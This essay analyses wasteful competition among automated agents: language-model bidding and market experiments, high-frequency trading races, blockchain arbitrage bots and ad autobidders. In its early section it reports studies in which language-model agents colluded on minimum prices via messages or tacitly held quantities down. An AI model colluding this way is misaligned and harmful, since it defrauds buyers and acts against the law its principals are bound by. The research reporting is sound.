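Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. An experiment tested language models for this tendency in 6,500 trials of a two-stage investment task. In 4,000 trials, a single model acted as investor or adviser and showed very little escalation. In another 500, several models discussed the decision. Groups with a hierarchy escalated 46.2% of the time, and groups of equals 99.2%. In the remaining 2,000 trials, models under both organisational and personal pressure gave the failing division about 69% of the money on average.

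A firm that lets a committee of agents decide when to stop bidding might therefore get worse decisions than it would from one agent, though this is an extrapolation because the investment task had no rival. The good results for single models may not carry over to contests either. In the all-pay auction, raising from 95 to 105 can be the right choice for a bidder who correctly ignores the 95 already lost, so even a model without sunk-cost bias could end up in a bidding war. To avoid one, it would have to look ahead before the first bid or reach some understanding with its rival.

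### When restraint helps and when it harms

Agents could spend more or less than the equilibrium amount, and the two errors harm different parties. In the two-person lottery for $1,000, theory predicts total spending of $500. If each agent spends $400, together they use up $300 more than predicted. If each spends $50, together they save $400 and still have even chances of winning.

Low bids benefit society if the money would have been wasted, but a sponsor who wanted the work gets less of it for the same prize. In Yao and colleagues' network game, the bids are payments to the network's operator, so low bids leave the operator with less money without saving any resources.

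Restraint is most clearly harmful in price competition. When sellers cut prices, the money they give up goes to their customers, so keeping prices high avoids no waste. It also prevents some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller.

Several experiments suggest that language models can drift into this kind of restraint. In a second game, Yao and colleagues had two agents choose quantities, with the profit per unit falling as the total rose. Both began at the equilibrium of 5 units and had cut back to 3.75 by the fifth round, which raised each agent's profit from 25 to about 28. If they were sellers, customers would get a quarter less of the product. When the experimenters made the rival increase its quantity, the agent retaliated, and it forgave the rival after a large cut. In the final round it went back to the quantity that was best for itself. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*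 (2026) reports a similar result over 100 periods. A language model facing a player that always chose the equilibrium quantity learned to do the same, but two language models facing each other ended up with prices above the equilibrium.

Yao and colleagues found that this cooperation broke down among more than two agents when they could see only the total of everyone's choices. Agents also acted in their own interest when one of two agents valued the prize much more than the other. These limits matter for real contests, where job applicants and programmers competing for a bounty usually know even less about what their rivals are spending.

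Messages make coordination easier. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, trade over eight rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximise its total profit and explained how to send messages, without suggesting a use for them. Models from every major developer used the messages to agree on minimum prices or take turns winning. When sellers could not message each other, some made private deals with a buyer instead.

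A separate model, o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 out of 10 in 75% of games, o3 itself in 51%, and an early version of Grok 3 in 19%. These scores are one model's judgement and don't measure how much the buyers lost. The agents' prompt also defined their role as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled by another system, which may have discouraged them from considering the law. An obvious next test is to add an explicit ban on price-fixing to the prompt. Agents can also collude without messages, as even simple learning algorithms can learn to hold down bids in advertising auctions.

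### How far the results depend on models and prompts

Many of these models are out of date. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, four of the five models in Shah and colleagues' auctions are several generations old, and the price-fixing experiment used models from 2025. Yao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Affonso's set includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but newer models have replaced those too.

Newer models may well bid closer to theory in textbook auctions, as GPT-5-mini did, but cooperation shows no such trend. Across games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso found that the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four versions. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5%. The comparison between large and small models is rough, because the large ones faced only scripted opponents, with one trial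 for each combination. Even so, a firm that upgrades its agent could unintentionally get one that competes quite differently.

Prompts matter at least as much. In the network game, changing the instructions reduced the share of the prize that the same model used up from half to 15% or less. In Broadley and Huang's experiments with GPT-3.5, an agent told to calculate its possible gains and losses before acting refused to open the bidding in three games out of four. When the prompts contained nothing about communicating, the agents made no attempt to work together.

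The amount of reasoning a user pays for can change the outcome too. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) put language models in charge of a shop competing with three scripted rivals for 24 customers. GPT-5.4 earned $266 at its default setting and $1,936 with high reasoning effort. In a market like this, paying for more reasoning is a form of contest spending. Because the rivals were scripted, the benchmark can't show how much of the extra profit would remain if rivals also paid for more reasoning.

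## Speed races between trading algorithms on stock exchanges

High-frequency trading firms compete largely by paying for speed. Their AI agents are specialised algorithms, not language models, and can decide on an order within a few microseconds (millionths of a second).

On most exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price. Market makers are firms that post both kinds of offer and profit from the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. An offer stands until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it, so news can make its price out of date.

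Suppose a market maker in New York is offering 1,000 shares of an index fund at $100.01. The price of a futures contract on the same index jumps in Chicago, and the shares are now worth $100.06. The market maker's algorithm sends a cancellation, while nine other firms' algorithms send orders to buy at the old price. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the firm that sent it gains $50 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage, because the profit comes from acting on public information with less delay (latency) than anyone else.

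Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the speed race on exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if all ten firms see the jump at the same instant and own identical equipment, one message has to come first, and its sender takes the whole prize. The market maker's one message competes with nine others, so the market maker loses 90% of the time.

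A slightly faster firm would win every race, so this is close to an all-pay auction, except that a firm buys its speed once and then uses it in thousands of races. Suppose two equally fast firms split $10 million a year in sniping profits, and a faster line costs $3 million a year. If only one firm buys the line, it makes $7 million and its rival makes nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and make $2 million each instead of $5 million. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, so together they spend $6 million of the $10 million on lines that give neither an advantage.

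In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. Budish and colleagues tracked one trade that depended on this route, between an S&P 500 future and a fund that follows the same index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each unit traded hardly changed. They valued the trade at about $75 million a year. Faster equipment made the prize harder to win without making it smaller. The earlier examples, in which effort takes fewer resources, also assumed that the prize stays the same size.

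In the model, ordinary investors pay for the race. In the ten-firm example, each sniper expects to make $5 from a jump (a tenth of $50), and the market maker expects to lose $45. The market maker will keep posting offers only if it earns as much as it would by sniping, so it has to make $50 from ordinary trades between jumps. If there are 100 such trades, each costs an investor 50 cents more. Market makers also offer fewer shares at a time, because a sniper takes all of an outdated offer while most investors want only part of it.

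### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary exchange data omit the firms that lose a race, because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the public list of offers. A researcher sees the trade but not the other firms that tried to make it. However, the exchange does send each losing firm a failure message, and *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses these messages to identify races. The paper's data, obtained through the UK's financial regulator, include all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the FTSE 350, an index of the largest UK companies, over 43 trading days in 2015.

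A race was counted when at least two participants went for the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second acted too soon to be responding to the first. The cut-off for "too soon" averaged about 200 microseconds. The average stock in the FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies) had 537 races a day. Random arrivals would have produced fewer than 14, even if the whole day had been as busy as its busiest half-hour, so chance can explain few of them.

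Each of these stocks had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day in a typical FTSE 100 stock and accounted for about 22% of trading volume. They were so close that in about 4% of them, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

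Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and most of the losses in races in FTSE 100 stocks. Snipers won about 90% of races, and market makers cancelling their quotes won about 10%. This split matches the ten-firm example, but for a different reason. The average race had only about three participants, and market makers outside the top six seldom tried to cancel in time.

The average race was worth about £2. Total race profits were 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax. At the higher rate, it is about £53 on a £1 million trade. Investors outside races paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, measured from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Without latency arbitrage, that cost would fall by 17% (0.53 divided by the current cost), provided market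 makers passed on the whole saving.

These results depend heavily on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading volume in races | Tax on all trading (basis points) | Fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
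| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The best-known figure, about $5 billion a year worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), comes from applying the London rate to global share trading in 2018. It leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, and ignores differences between countries, such as the larger number of competing exchanges in the United States. I trust the London figures much more than the global one.

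### Newer evidence

The London data are now more than ten years old. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi studied four large US stocks from December 2023 to December 2025 in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026). Orders and cancellations clustered about 29 microseconds after the previous event, roughly the time a message takes to go from the exchange to a nearby trader and back. About a quarter of all events came sooner, too soon to be reactions to the previous event.

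Some of these are probably races, but others are orders that arrived close together by chance. The one-quarter figure can't be compared with London's 22%, because almost all of the events are offers being placed or cancelled, and only about 2% are trades. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of US futures data, treats races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive microseconds apart, but it can't confirm this either, because the public feed leaves out failed attempts.

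The race has sped up more recently on crypto exchanges. According to *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026), the largest share of one kind of arbitrage on Binance moved from delays of 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per trade fell over the same period, unlike in the S&P 500 example, so the prize may not always stay the same as traders get faster.

These studies can't show whether machine learning has changed the race, because public feeds don't identify who sent an order or what kind of software chose it. Language models are too slow to choose orders in a race that firms win by 5 microseconds, but they could write the trading code or look for useful signals beforehand. If that made every firm's code a little faster, the prize would stay the same and firms would have the same reason to keep spending. It could also help new firms enter, although they would still need fast lines and space near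 the exchange.

Language models might matter more when the news is a company announcement and understanding the text takes longer than sending the order. A firm with a better model would then briefly know something its rivals didn't. Its profit would come from better information as well as speed, so it would not meet the strict definition of latency arbitrage.

### How much of the prize is waste?

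The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize, not of the resources firms use up competing for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms keep $1 billion as profit, pay exchanges $1.5 billion for fast data and connections, and spend $2.5 billion on cables, chips and engineers. The dissipation rate would be 80%, but the payments to exchanges are mostly transfers, so the waste would be closer to $2.5 billion. Aquilina and colleagues measured the prize but not the spending, so their data don't show the real split. Six firms dominate the races, which suggests that entry is hard. If so, a fair part of the prize may be profit.

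The true loss could also be larger than the spending on races. Wider spreads discourage some investors from making trades that would have benefited both sides, and this loss doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

Automated trading has also benefited investors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that it narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Budish and colleagues don't dispute that spreads have fallen since the days of human traders, but argue that they are still wider than they need to be. The last few microseconds of speed probably add very little to the accuracy of prices, since in a typical race the loser would have made the same trade almost immediately afterwards.

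### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together. They first suggested an interval of one second, then a tenth of a second in the 2015 journal version of their paper.

Suppose the same offer of 1,000 shares at $100.01 is made on an exchange that holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. The news arrives 40 milliseconds after the last auction and raises the value of each share to $100.06.

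1. The market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel, which is far more than a fast algorithm needs. If it cancels, there is nothing left to snipe.
2. Suppose it doesn't. One sniper bids $100.04 for the 1,000 shares and another bids $100.05. Neither can see the other's bid, and it makes no difference which arrives first.
3. At the end of the interval, the exchange sets a single price at which the number of shares wanted equals the number on offer. Here that is between $100.04 and $100.05, and the higher bidder gets the shares.

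The market maker loses at most $20 instead of $50, and more bidders would push the price closer to $100.06. Snipers now compete on price, so the market maker receives the money that the snipers would otherwise have had reason to spend on speed.

Speed still has some value in batch auctions, because news can arrive just before an auction closes. If auctions are held every 100 milliseconds, a firm that is one millisecond faster than its rival benefits only if the news arrives in one particular millisecond of the interval, so its lead is worth about 1% of what it would be in continuous trading. A longer interval reduces this value further but makes everyone wait longer to trade. Batch auctions also don't limit how much firms spend on predicting prices, and that spending may or may not be useful.

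### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Delaying every message equally doesn't change whether the sniper's order or the market maker's cancellation arrives first. But it helps protect offers that the exchange keeps in line with prices elsewhere, because the exchange can update them while the sniper's order is waiting.

An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade against an existing offer, but not cancellations. With a three-millisecond delay, a market maker can react almost three milliseconds later than the fastest sniper and still cancel its offer in time. However, the delay makes posted offers less dependable. If an investor buys on several exchanges at once, market makers could see the first purchase and cancel their offers elsewhere before the investor's other orders get through.

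### Why exchanges have kept continuous trading

Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals for exchange speed bumps from 2015 to 2019, by the Investors' Exchange (IEX), the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX, which delays all incoming orders equally. In 2020 it rejected the EDGA proposal, which would have delayed only orders that trade against existing offers. According to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), all 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading that year.

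Exchanges have a financial reason to keep continuous trading, because they sell the fast data feeds and connections that firms need for the speed race. For example, two exchanges might each earn $50 million a year from these sales. If one switches to batch auctions, cheaper trading attracts investors and its income rises to $70 million, while the other's drops to $5 million. If the other then switches too, investors have no reason to prefer either exchange, and each earns $10 million. An exchange that expects to be copied therefore has little reason to go first, even though investors would gain if both switched. A new exchange has no speed income to lose, but established ones could copy it as soon as it began to take their customers.

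## Arbitrage bots on blockchains

Many blockchains publish failed orders, which stock exchanges keep out of public view. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers copy and check. New transactions are added in batches called blocks. On Ethereum and similar chains, a transaction can run a small program. Programmers have used this to build automatic exchanges, where customers trade against pools of tokens and each purchase of a token raises its price.

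Suppose a token costs $100 in two pools, and a large purchase pushes the price in the first pool up to $101. A bot can buy the token in the second pool and sell it in the first, for a profit of nearly $1. This is called arbitrage, and only the first bot to do it profits, because its trades close the price gap.

Every computer that checks the chain has to run every transaction. Chains measure this work in units called gas, and the sender pays a fee equal to the gas used times a price per unit. The sender still pays if the transaction runs but there is nothing to trade.

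Who gets the profit depends on the order in which transactions run. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) used the term "miner extractable value" for the value available from controlling that order. The name refers to the miners who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time. The usual term is now "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

Most of the bots that compete for MEV are scripted programs, not language models. A typical one reads some prices, trades if it calculates that it would profit, and otherwise stops. These bots are worth studying because their contest leaves unusually good records. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) points out that stock traders can cancel and resubmit orders for free, and that what they spend on speed is private. On the cheaper chains that Capponi and Zhu studied, a losing attempt often costs a fee and stays on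 the public record. The record leaves out spending on servers and programmers' pay, so it gives only a lower bound on what the bots' owners spend.

### From bidding wars to blind probing

On early Ethereum, anyone could see transactions waiting to enter a block, and miners usually gave priority to those offering the highest gas price. Bots that spotted the same arbitrage therefore tried to outbid each other, in what Daian and colleagues call priority gas auctions. In one auction, the first bot offered 25.10 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) per unit of gas. A rival offered 25.00 about 1.6 seconds later and raised its bid to 28.75 after another 31 milliseconds. The first bot then bid 28.81 after another 55 milliseconds. New blocks came about every 15 seconds, so bots had time for many more rounds.

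Each new bid replaced the same bot's previous one, so a long bidding war did not fill the block with copies. The winner's fee went to the miner, so most of the bidding was a transfer. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks now hold auctions for these opportunities and filter out most losing bids before they reach the chain.

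The contest takes another form on layer-2 networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, which run transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and periodically record the results there. These networks hide pending transactions, so by the time a bot sees the trade that opened a price gap, another bot may have closed the gap. Many bots therefore send transactions before they know whether there is a profit to be made, a practice called speculative probing. When such a transaction runs, it checks prices in dozens of pools and trades only if it finds a profit, which most do not.

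Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) analyzes a successful arbitrage on Base that made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. For every transaction that traded, the same bot sent about 350 that didn't. It used about 132 million gas per success, enough to fill nearly four Ethereum blocks. A simple two-step arbitrage can take as little as 200,000 gas, so the bot used roughly 650 times as much computing as the trade needed, not counting its rivals' attempts. If $0.12 was a typical profit, the bot would lose money if each failure cost more than about 0.03 cents.

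### Why low fees can raise waste

Wang and colleagues give a simple account of how many probes to expect. Suppose a customer's trade opens an arbitrage worth *V* at an unpredictable point in a block, and bots have scattered *S* probes through the block at random. The first probe after the trade wins. The trade is equally likely to fall into any of the *S* + 1 gaps before, between and after the probes, and only in the last gap does nobody win. Each probe therefore wins with probability 1/(*S* + 1). If anyone can enter, bots add probes until the expected prize equals the fee *f*:

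```
V / (S + 1)  =  f        so        S  =  V/f - 1
```

With a $1 prize and a one-cent fee, there are 99 probes, which cost $0.99 in total. If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, the number of probes rises to 999, and they cost just under $1 in total.

Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Timing Games*, reach almost the same result for a small number of bots that choose when to send their probes. A later probe can capture any opportunity that has appeared by then, but if its timing is predictable, a rival can send one just before it. The bots therefore have to randomise their timing. In the symmetric equilibrium they break even on average, and the expected number of probes lies between *V*/*f* − 1 and *V*/*f*, even with only two bots.

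As in the earlier result, lower fees let the bots send more probes for the same money. Here, though, the fees go mostly to the chain's operator, so they are largely a transfer, and the waste is the computing. Suppose, as an invented figure, that processing each probe costs the network 0.2 cents. With a one-cent fee, the 99 probes use up about $0.20 of resources. With a fee of a tenth of a cent, the 999 probes use up about $2, twice the value of the prize. The dissipation rate is close to 100% in both cases, but waste can exceed the prize in the second because the bots no longer pay the full cost of the computing they use.

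The probes also burden people who don't run the bots. When blocks are full, probes crowd out some users and raise fees for the rest. When blocks have spare room, users hardly notice the probes, but every computer that keeps a full copy of the chain still has to run them. Companies that organise blockchain data for others have to process them too, and Wang and colleagues report that several, including Etherscan, announced an end to free access to their Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

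The operator may have little reason to object to probing. In Wang and colleagues' model, probing never lowers fee revenue, and it raises revenue most in the conditions where it harms customers most. Some of the bots' activity is also useful, since a successful arbitrage brings prices back into line for the next customer, but one trade is enough to do that.

Real bots probably don't spend the whole prize competing for it. Flashbots traced more than 80% of the probing in a sample of Base blocks to two operators, which suggests that entry is harder than the model assumes. In a discussion of their research, Wu and Öz say that the bots' owners seem to keep a large surplus and pay only a little to the chain. That would lower the dissipation rate without reducing the amount of computing the bots use.

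### How much capacity the bots use

According to Flashbots, Base processed about 15 million gas per second in November 2024, of which transactions other than probes used 12 million. Over the next four months Base added another 11 million gas per second, but the amount used by non-probe transactions hardly changed. This implies that probes' share of gas rose from a fifth to a little over half, close to the 56% that Flashbots counted directly for February 2025. Those probes paid only 14% of the fees. Non-probe activity began to grow again at the end of February.

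*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) measured three networks in the first quarter of 2025. Arbitrage bots used 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, but only 7% on Arbitrum. They paid 23% of the fees on Base and 17% on Optimism. *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Category Labs' summary of its research with Wang and colleagues, puts the bots' share of gas at around a quarter on Base and Arbitrum over the whole of 2025. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) found that failed arbitrage attempts used about 21% of gas on Base from June 2025 to February 2026.

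| Source | Chain and period | What it counts | Share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | Base, February 2025 | Transactions that check prices at least four times and move no tokens | 56% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | Base, January–March 2025 | Everything sent to arbitrage bots, including successful trades | 51% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | Optimism, January–March 2025 | The same | 55% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | Arbitrum, January–March 2025 | The same | 7% |
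| Category Labs | Base and Arbitrum, 2025 | Everything sent to bots that probe often and rarely trade | About 25% |
| Wu and Öz | Base, June 2025–February 2026 | Failed attempts by arbitrage bots | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues | Base, March–June 2026 | Everything sent to bots that probe often and rarely trade | Mostly below 10% |

Most of the disagreement about Base comes from timing. Wang and colleagues' daily series also peaks above 50% in early 2025, then falls as Base changes its rules. Whether a study counts successful trades makes little difference, because those trades used only 1.3% of Base's gas in Wu and Öz's data.

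The estimates for Arbitrum are harder to reconcile. Solmaz and colleagues count only bots whose trades start and end with the same token. Wang and colleagues also include bots that keep checking whether a borrower's collateral has fallen far enough for them to seize and sell it. Probing on Arbitrum also made up a larger share of gas in late 2025 than Solmaz and colleagues found at the start of the year. Both differences raise the later estimate, but the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

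The low figure for Arbitrum in early 2025 has three plausible causes. Arbitrum already had a minimum fee, while fees on Base and Optimism could fall almost to zero when demand was low. Arbitrum also produced a block about every quarter of a second instead of every two seconds, so a bot that waited for new information lost less time. And it had not raised its capacity, while Base had raised its own roughly tenfold after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made layer-2 transactions much cheaper. Of the arbitrage bots' transactions that touched an exchange, the share that made a trade was about 53% on Arbitrum, 6% on Base, 12% on Optimism and 96% on Ethereum itself.

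Wu and Öz's main contribution is to separate bots that wait from bots that probe. They examined the inner steps of about 360,000 successful arbitrages to see whether the bot had already chosen its route when the transaction ran (waiting) or was still searching (probing). Waiting bots failed about three times for every success, usually because the opportunity had gone, while probing bots failed about 192 times for every success. Probing bots made 23% of the successful arbitrages and 95% of the failed attempts. In an average week, 30 to 50 of them could produce around 20 million failures.

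Probing also cost the bots more in fees. At an illustrative $3,000 per ether, a probing bot paid about $0.76 in fees for each successful arbitrage, counting its failures, and a waiting bot paid about $0.29. Probing can still make sense when new tokens appear and nobody has yet mapped the profitable routes between pools. Two token launches in September 2025 drew hundreds of probing bots, a clear case of free entry. Of the 504 active that month, 464 appeared for the first time and never came back.

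Flashbots concludes that MEV has become the main limit on how far blockchains can grow. Wang and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim. Across 912 days on Base, a 1% increase in capacity was associated with a 1.64% increase in gas used for probing. But bots profit from customers' trades, and in their model the share of gas used for probing levels off if customer demand grows with capacity. Bots are therefore most likely to absorb new capacity when a chain adds it ahead of demand.

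### Less capacity and smaller blocks

Base tried cutting capacity in June 2025, when it lowered its target for gas per block by about 29%. In the next 30 days, gas used for probing fell by 34%, but gas used for everything else fell by 24%. That is a large loss for customers, although a quieter market may explain some of both declines.

In July 2025, Base began dividing each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices called Flashblocks. The early slices have little room, so a transaction that checks dozens of pools may not fit, while one with a route already chosen does. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with four weeks after. Probing bots fell from 63% of active arbitrage bots to 25%. The waiting bots' success rate rose from about 36% to 44%, probably because they had more recent prices.

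Yet the number of failed attempts barely changed, at 68 million before the reform and 71 million after, because the remaining bots checked fewer pools in each probe but sent many more probes. The share of gas used by failed attempts fell from between a third and a half to about 15%, as the heaviest bots left or cut back. The reform therefore removed a good deal of waste, which a count of failed transactions alone would miss.

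### Minimum fees

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times by February 2026. Wang and colleagues compared the days after each step with an equal number of days before it:

| Minimum gas price (gwei) | Change in probing gas | Change in other gas | Probing's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 0.0002 | −40% | +9% | 27% to 17% |
| 0.0002 to 0.0005 | −55% | +19% | 23% to 10% |
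| 0.0005 to 0.001 | +104% | −6% | 6% to 12% |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | +48% | −6% | 10% to 15% |
| 0.002 to 0.005 | −20% | −3% | 12% to 10% |

The simple model predicts that doubling the fee will roughly halve the number of probes for a given prize. The third and fourth steps each doubled the minimum fee, but probing rose. Wu and Öz found a surge of new opportunities at about that time, so the prize had probably grown. The second step overlapped with a year-end fall in trading, which could itself have reduced probing. No single row is good evidence of the fee's effect, but probing's share then stayed mostly below 10% from March to June 2026, which is harder to attribute to a few unusual weeks.

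The fee drove out the heavily probing bots that won only small prizes, while those that found valuable trades could afford many failures and stayed. A minimum fee should have this effect if it is meant to stop bots from using a lot of other people's computing power to win a few cents.

Arbitrum offers weaker evidence. It doubled its minimum gas price in January 2026, and over the next 90 days gas used for probing fell by 23%. Other gas use fell by 16%, so probing's share of gas fell only from 21.5% to 20%. Three short-lived bots produced 45% of February's probing, enough to hide any effect of the fee for several weeks.

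Customers also pay the minimum fee, though so far it is small. A reader who replied to Wu and Öz calculated that sending a digital dollar on Base costs about 0.04 cents at the current minimum, and argued for raising the minimum tenfold, which would keep the cost below half a cent. Wu and Öz agreed that this would eliminate most probing, but said that several waiting bots would still chase the same trade, and that the resulting failures might increase if former probers started to wait instead. A higher fee also rules out uses that need very cheap transactions, such as tiny automated payments.

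### Selling priority

Arbitrum introduced an auction called Timeboost in April 2025. Every minute, traders submit secret bids in a second-price auction for an express lane, and for the next minute all transactions except the winner's wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The auction is meant to give traders less reason to send many copies of the same transaction, since they can buy a head start instead. The winner's payment goes to Arbitrum's treasury, so it is a transfer rather than wasted effort.

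Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks for two months on either side of the auction's launch. They counted a transaction as redundant if the same sender had submitted an identical one within the previous two seconds. Redundant transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks, and combined revenue from failed copies and the auction rose by about the same amount. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, adjusted for trading volume and fees, the drop was between 36% and 44%. These are sizeable effects, but only one network adopted the auction, and two months is a short time for traders to adapt.

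Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, report less encouraging results over a longer period. In their data, which run to April 2026, about 30% of express-lane transactions failed. They conclude that the auction moved much of the waste into the express lane instead of removing it. This doesn't directly contradict Capponi and Zhu, because a trader can send fewer copies and still fail often. The failure rate for all Arbitrum transactions fell slightly, from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% after it. But in the last three months of 2025, bots that mostly probe still used more than a fifth of Arbitrum's gas.

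Competition in the auction also faded. Three firms won 99.74% of the rounds. One of them, Kairos, resells access to the express lane by the transaction, and in February 2026 it began offering a service suited to the other two, Selini Capital and Wintermute. They largely stopped bidding and appear to have become its customers. Losing a bidder can lower the price in a second-price auction, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. If two traders bid $30 and $25, the winner pays $25, but if they share a reseller and the next bid is $5, the reseller pays $5. The average price per round fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. Timeboost had raised about $7.1 million by then, but a treasury could not count on the same income in future.

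Lower auction revenue by itself only shifts money from the treasury to the traders. The waste comes from failed transactions, which increased after Kairos took over. Messias and Torres replayed six transactions that Kairos had sent in the same block, four of which had failed. Each succeeded when run alone at the start of the block, so the customers who bought express access from Kairos were apparently making each other's transactions fail.

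### Private order flow

Blind probing is partly a side effect of protecting customers. If bots can see a waiting purchase, they can buy first, push up the price and sell to the customer at a profit, which traders call frontrunning. Keeping waiting trades private prevents this, but it also hides opportunities that bots could otherwise find without probing.

Flashbots proposes letting bots see waiting trades only inside secure hardware. The hardware would let them trade after a customer but not before, and would stop them from passing on what they had seen. The bots would bid for the place directly behind the trade, and losing bids would take up no space on the chain. Flashbots builds auctions of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that chains need them. Öz works there, as do two of the three people who wrote *Timing Games*.

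It reports that bots have used a similar system on Ethereum for several months, which shows that the system can run but not how much waste it prevents. The 96% success rate on Ethereum is encouraging, but high fees there also discourage probing. Solmaz and colleagues doubt that auctions will transfer easily to layer-2 networks, because bots could flood the auctions with speculative bids and the short gaps between blocks leave little time to choose a winner. Flashbots agrees about the lack of time and expects auctions to limit how fast chains can produce blocks.

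More simply, the operator can test transactions privately and drop those that would fail, as the layer-2 network Unichain does. This spares waiting bots the fee when they lose a race. It does little about probes, because a probe that finds no profit usually finishes without an error and passes the test. The operator also has to do the testing, and bots that pay nothing for failed transactions have an incentive to submit more of them.

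## Automated bidders in advertising auctions

Unlike arbitrage bots, which often pay for failed attempts, advertisers who lose an online ad auction pay nothing, so any waste must come from something other than losing bids.

When somebody types a search or opens a web page, the search engine or site usually auctions the ad space in a fraction of a second. An advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions a day, too many to bid in by hand, so it gives a goal to a program called an autobidder, such as "get as many sales as possible for $1,000 a day, at no more than $20 each on average". The program then works out a bid for every auction. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, cite estimates that autobidders manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Autobidders are mostly optimisation algorithms that rely on machine-learning predictions,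 not language models, and the company running the auction often supplies them.

### How an autobidder chooses its bids

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), all at Google, set out the problem in a survey, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. Let *v_j* be the number of sales the advertiser can expect from winning auction *j* (0.1 for a one-in-ten chance of a sale), and *p_j* the price of winning it. Let *x_j* be 1 if the autobidder wins and 0 if it loses. With a budget *B* and a target cost per sale *T*, the autobidder tries to

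```
maximise      sum of v_j x_j
subject to    sum of p_j x_j  <=  B
              sum of p_j x_j  <=  T * (sum of v_j x_j)
```

In a second-price auction, the best solution is to bid the same multiple of *v_j* everywhere:

```
bid_j  =  v_j * (1 + T*a) / (a + b)
```

Here *a* is the number of extra sales the autobidder could get from one more dollar of slack in the cost target, and *b* is the number it could get from one more dollar of budget. Winning auction *j* brings in *v_j* sales. It also uses *p_j* dollars of budget, which could have bought *b p_j* sales elsewhere, and changes the slack in the cost target by *T v_j* − *p_j*. Winning is worthwhile whenever *p_j* is below the bid in the formula. Since the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding that amount wins every auction worth winning and no others.

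The values of *a* and *b* aren't known in advance, so the autobidder estimates them from past auctions and keeps correcting them. When the budget is the only limit, one simple method lowers bids slightly after an auction that costs more than the budget allows per auction on average, and raises them after one that costs less.

Suppose the target is an average of $20 per sale. An ad on one search costs $1 and has a 10% chance of leading to a sale, and an ad on another costs $1.50 and has a 5% chance. An autobidder that offered $20 per expected sale would bid $2 and $1, and win only the first. But buying both would cost $2.50 for 0.15 expected sales, an average of $16.67 per expected sale. That is within the target, so the autobidder raises its bids until it wins both, even though the first ad costs $10 per expected sale and the second costs $30.

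### Where the waste could be

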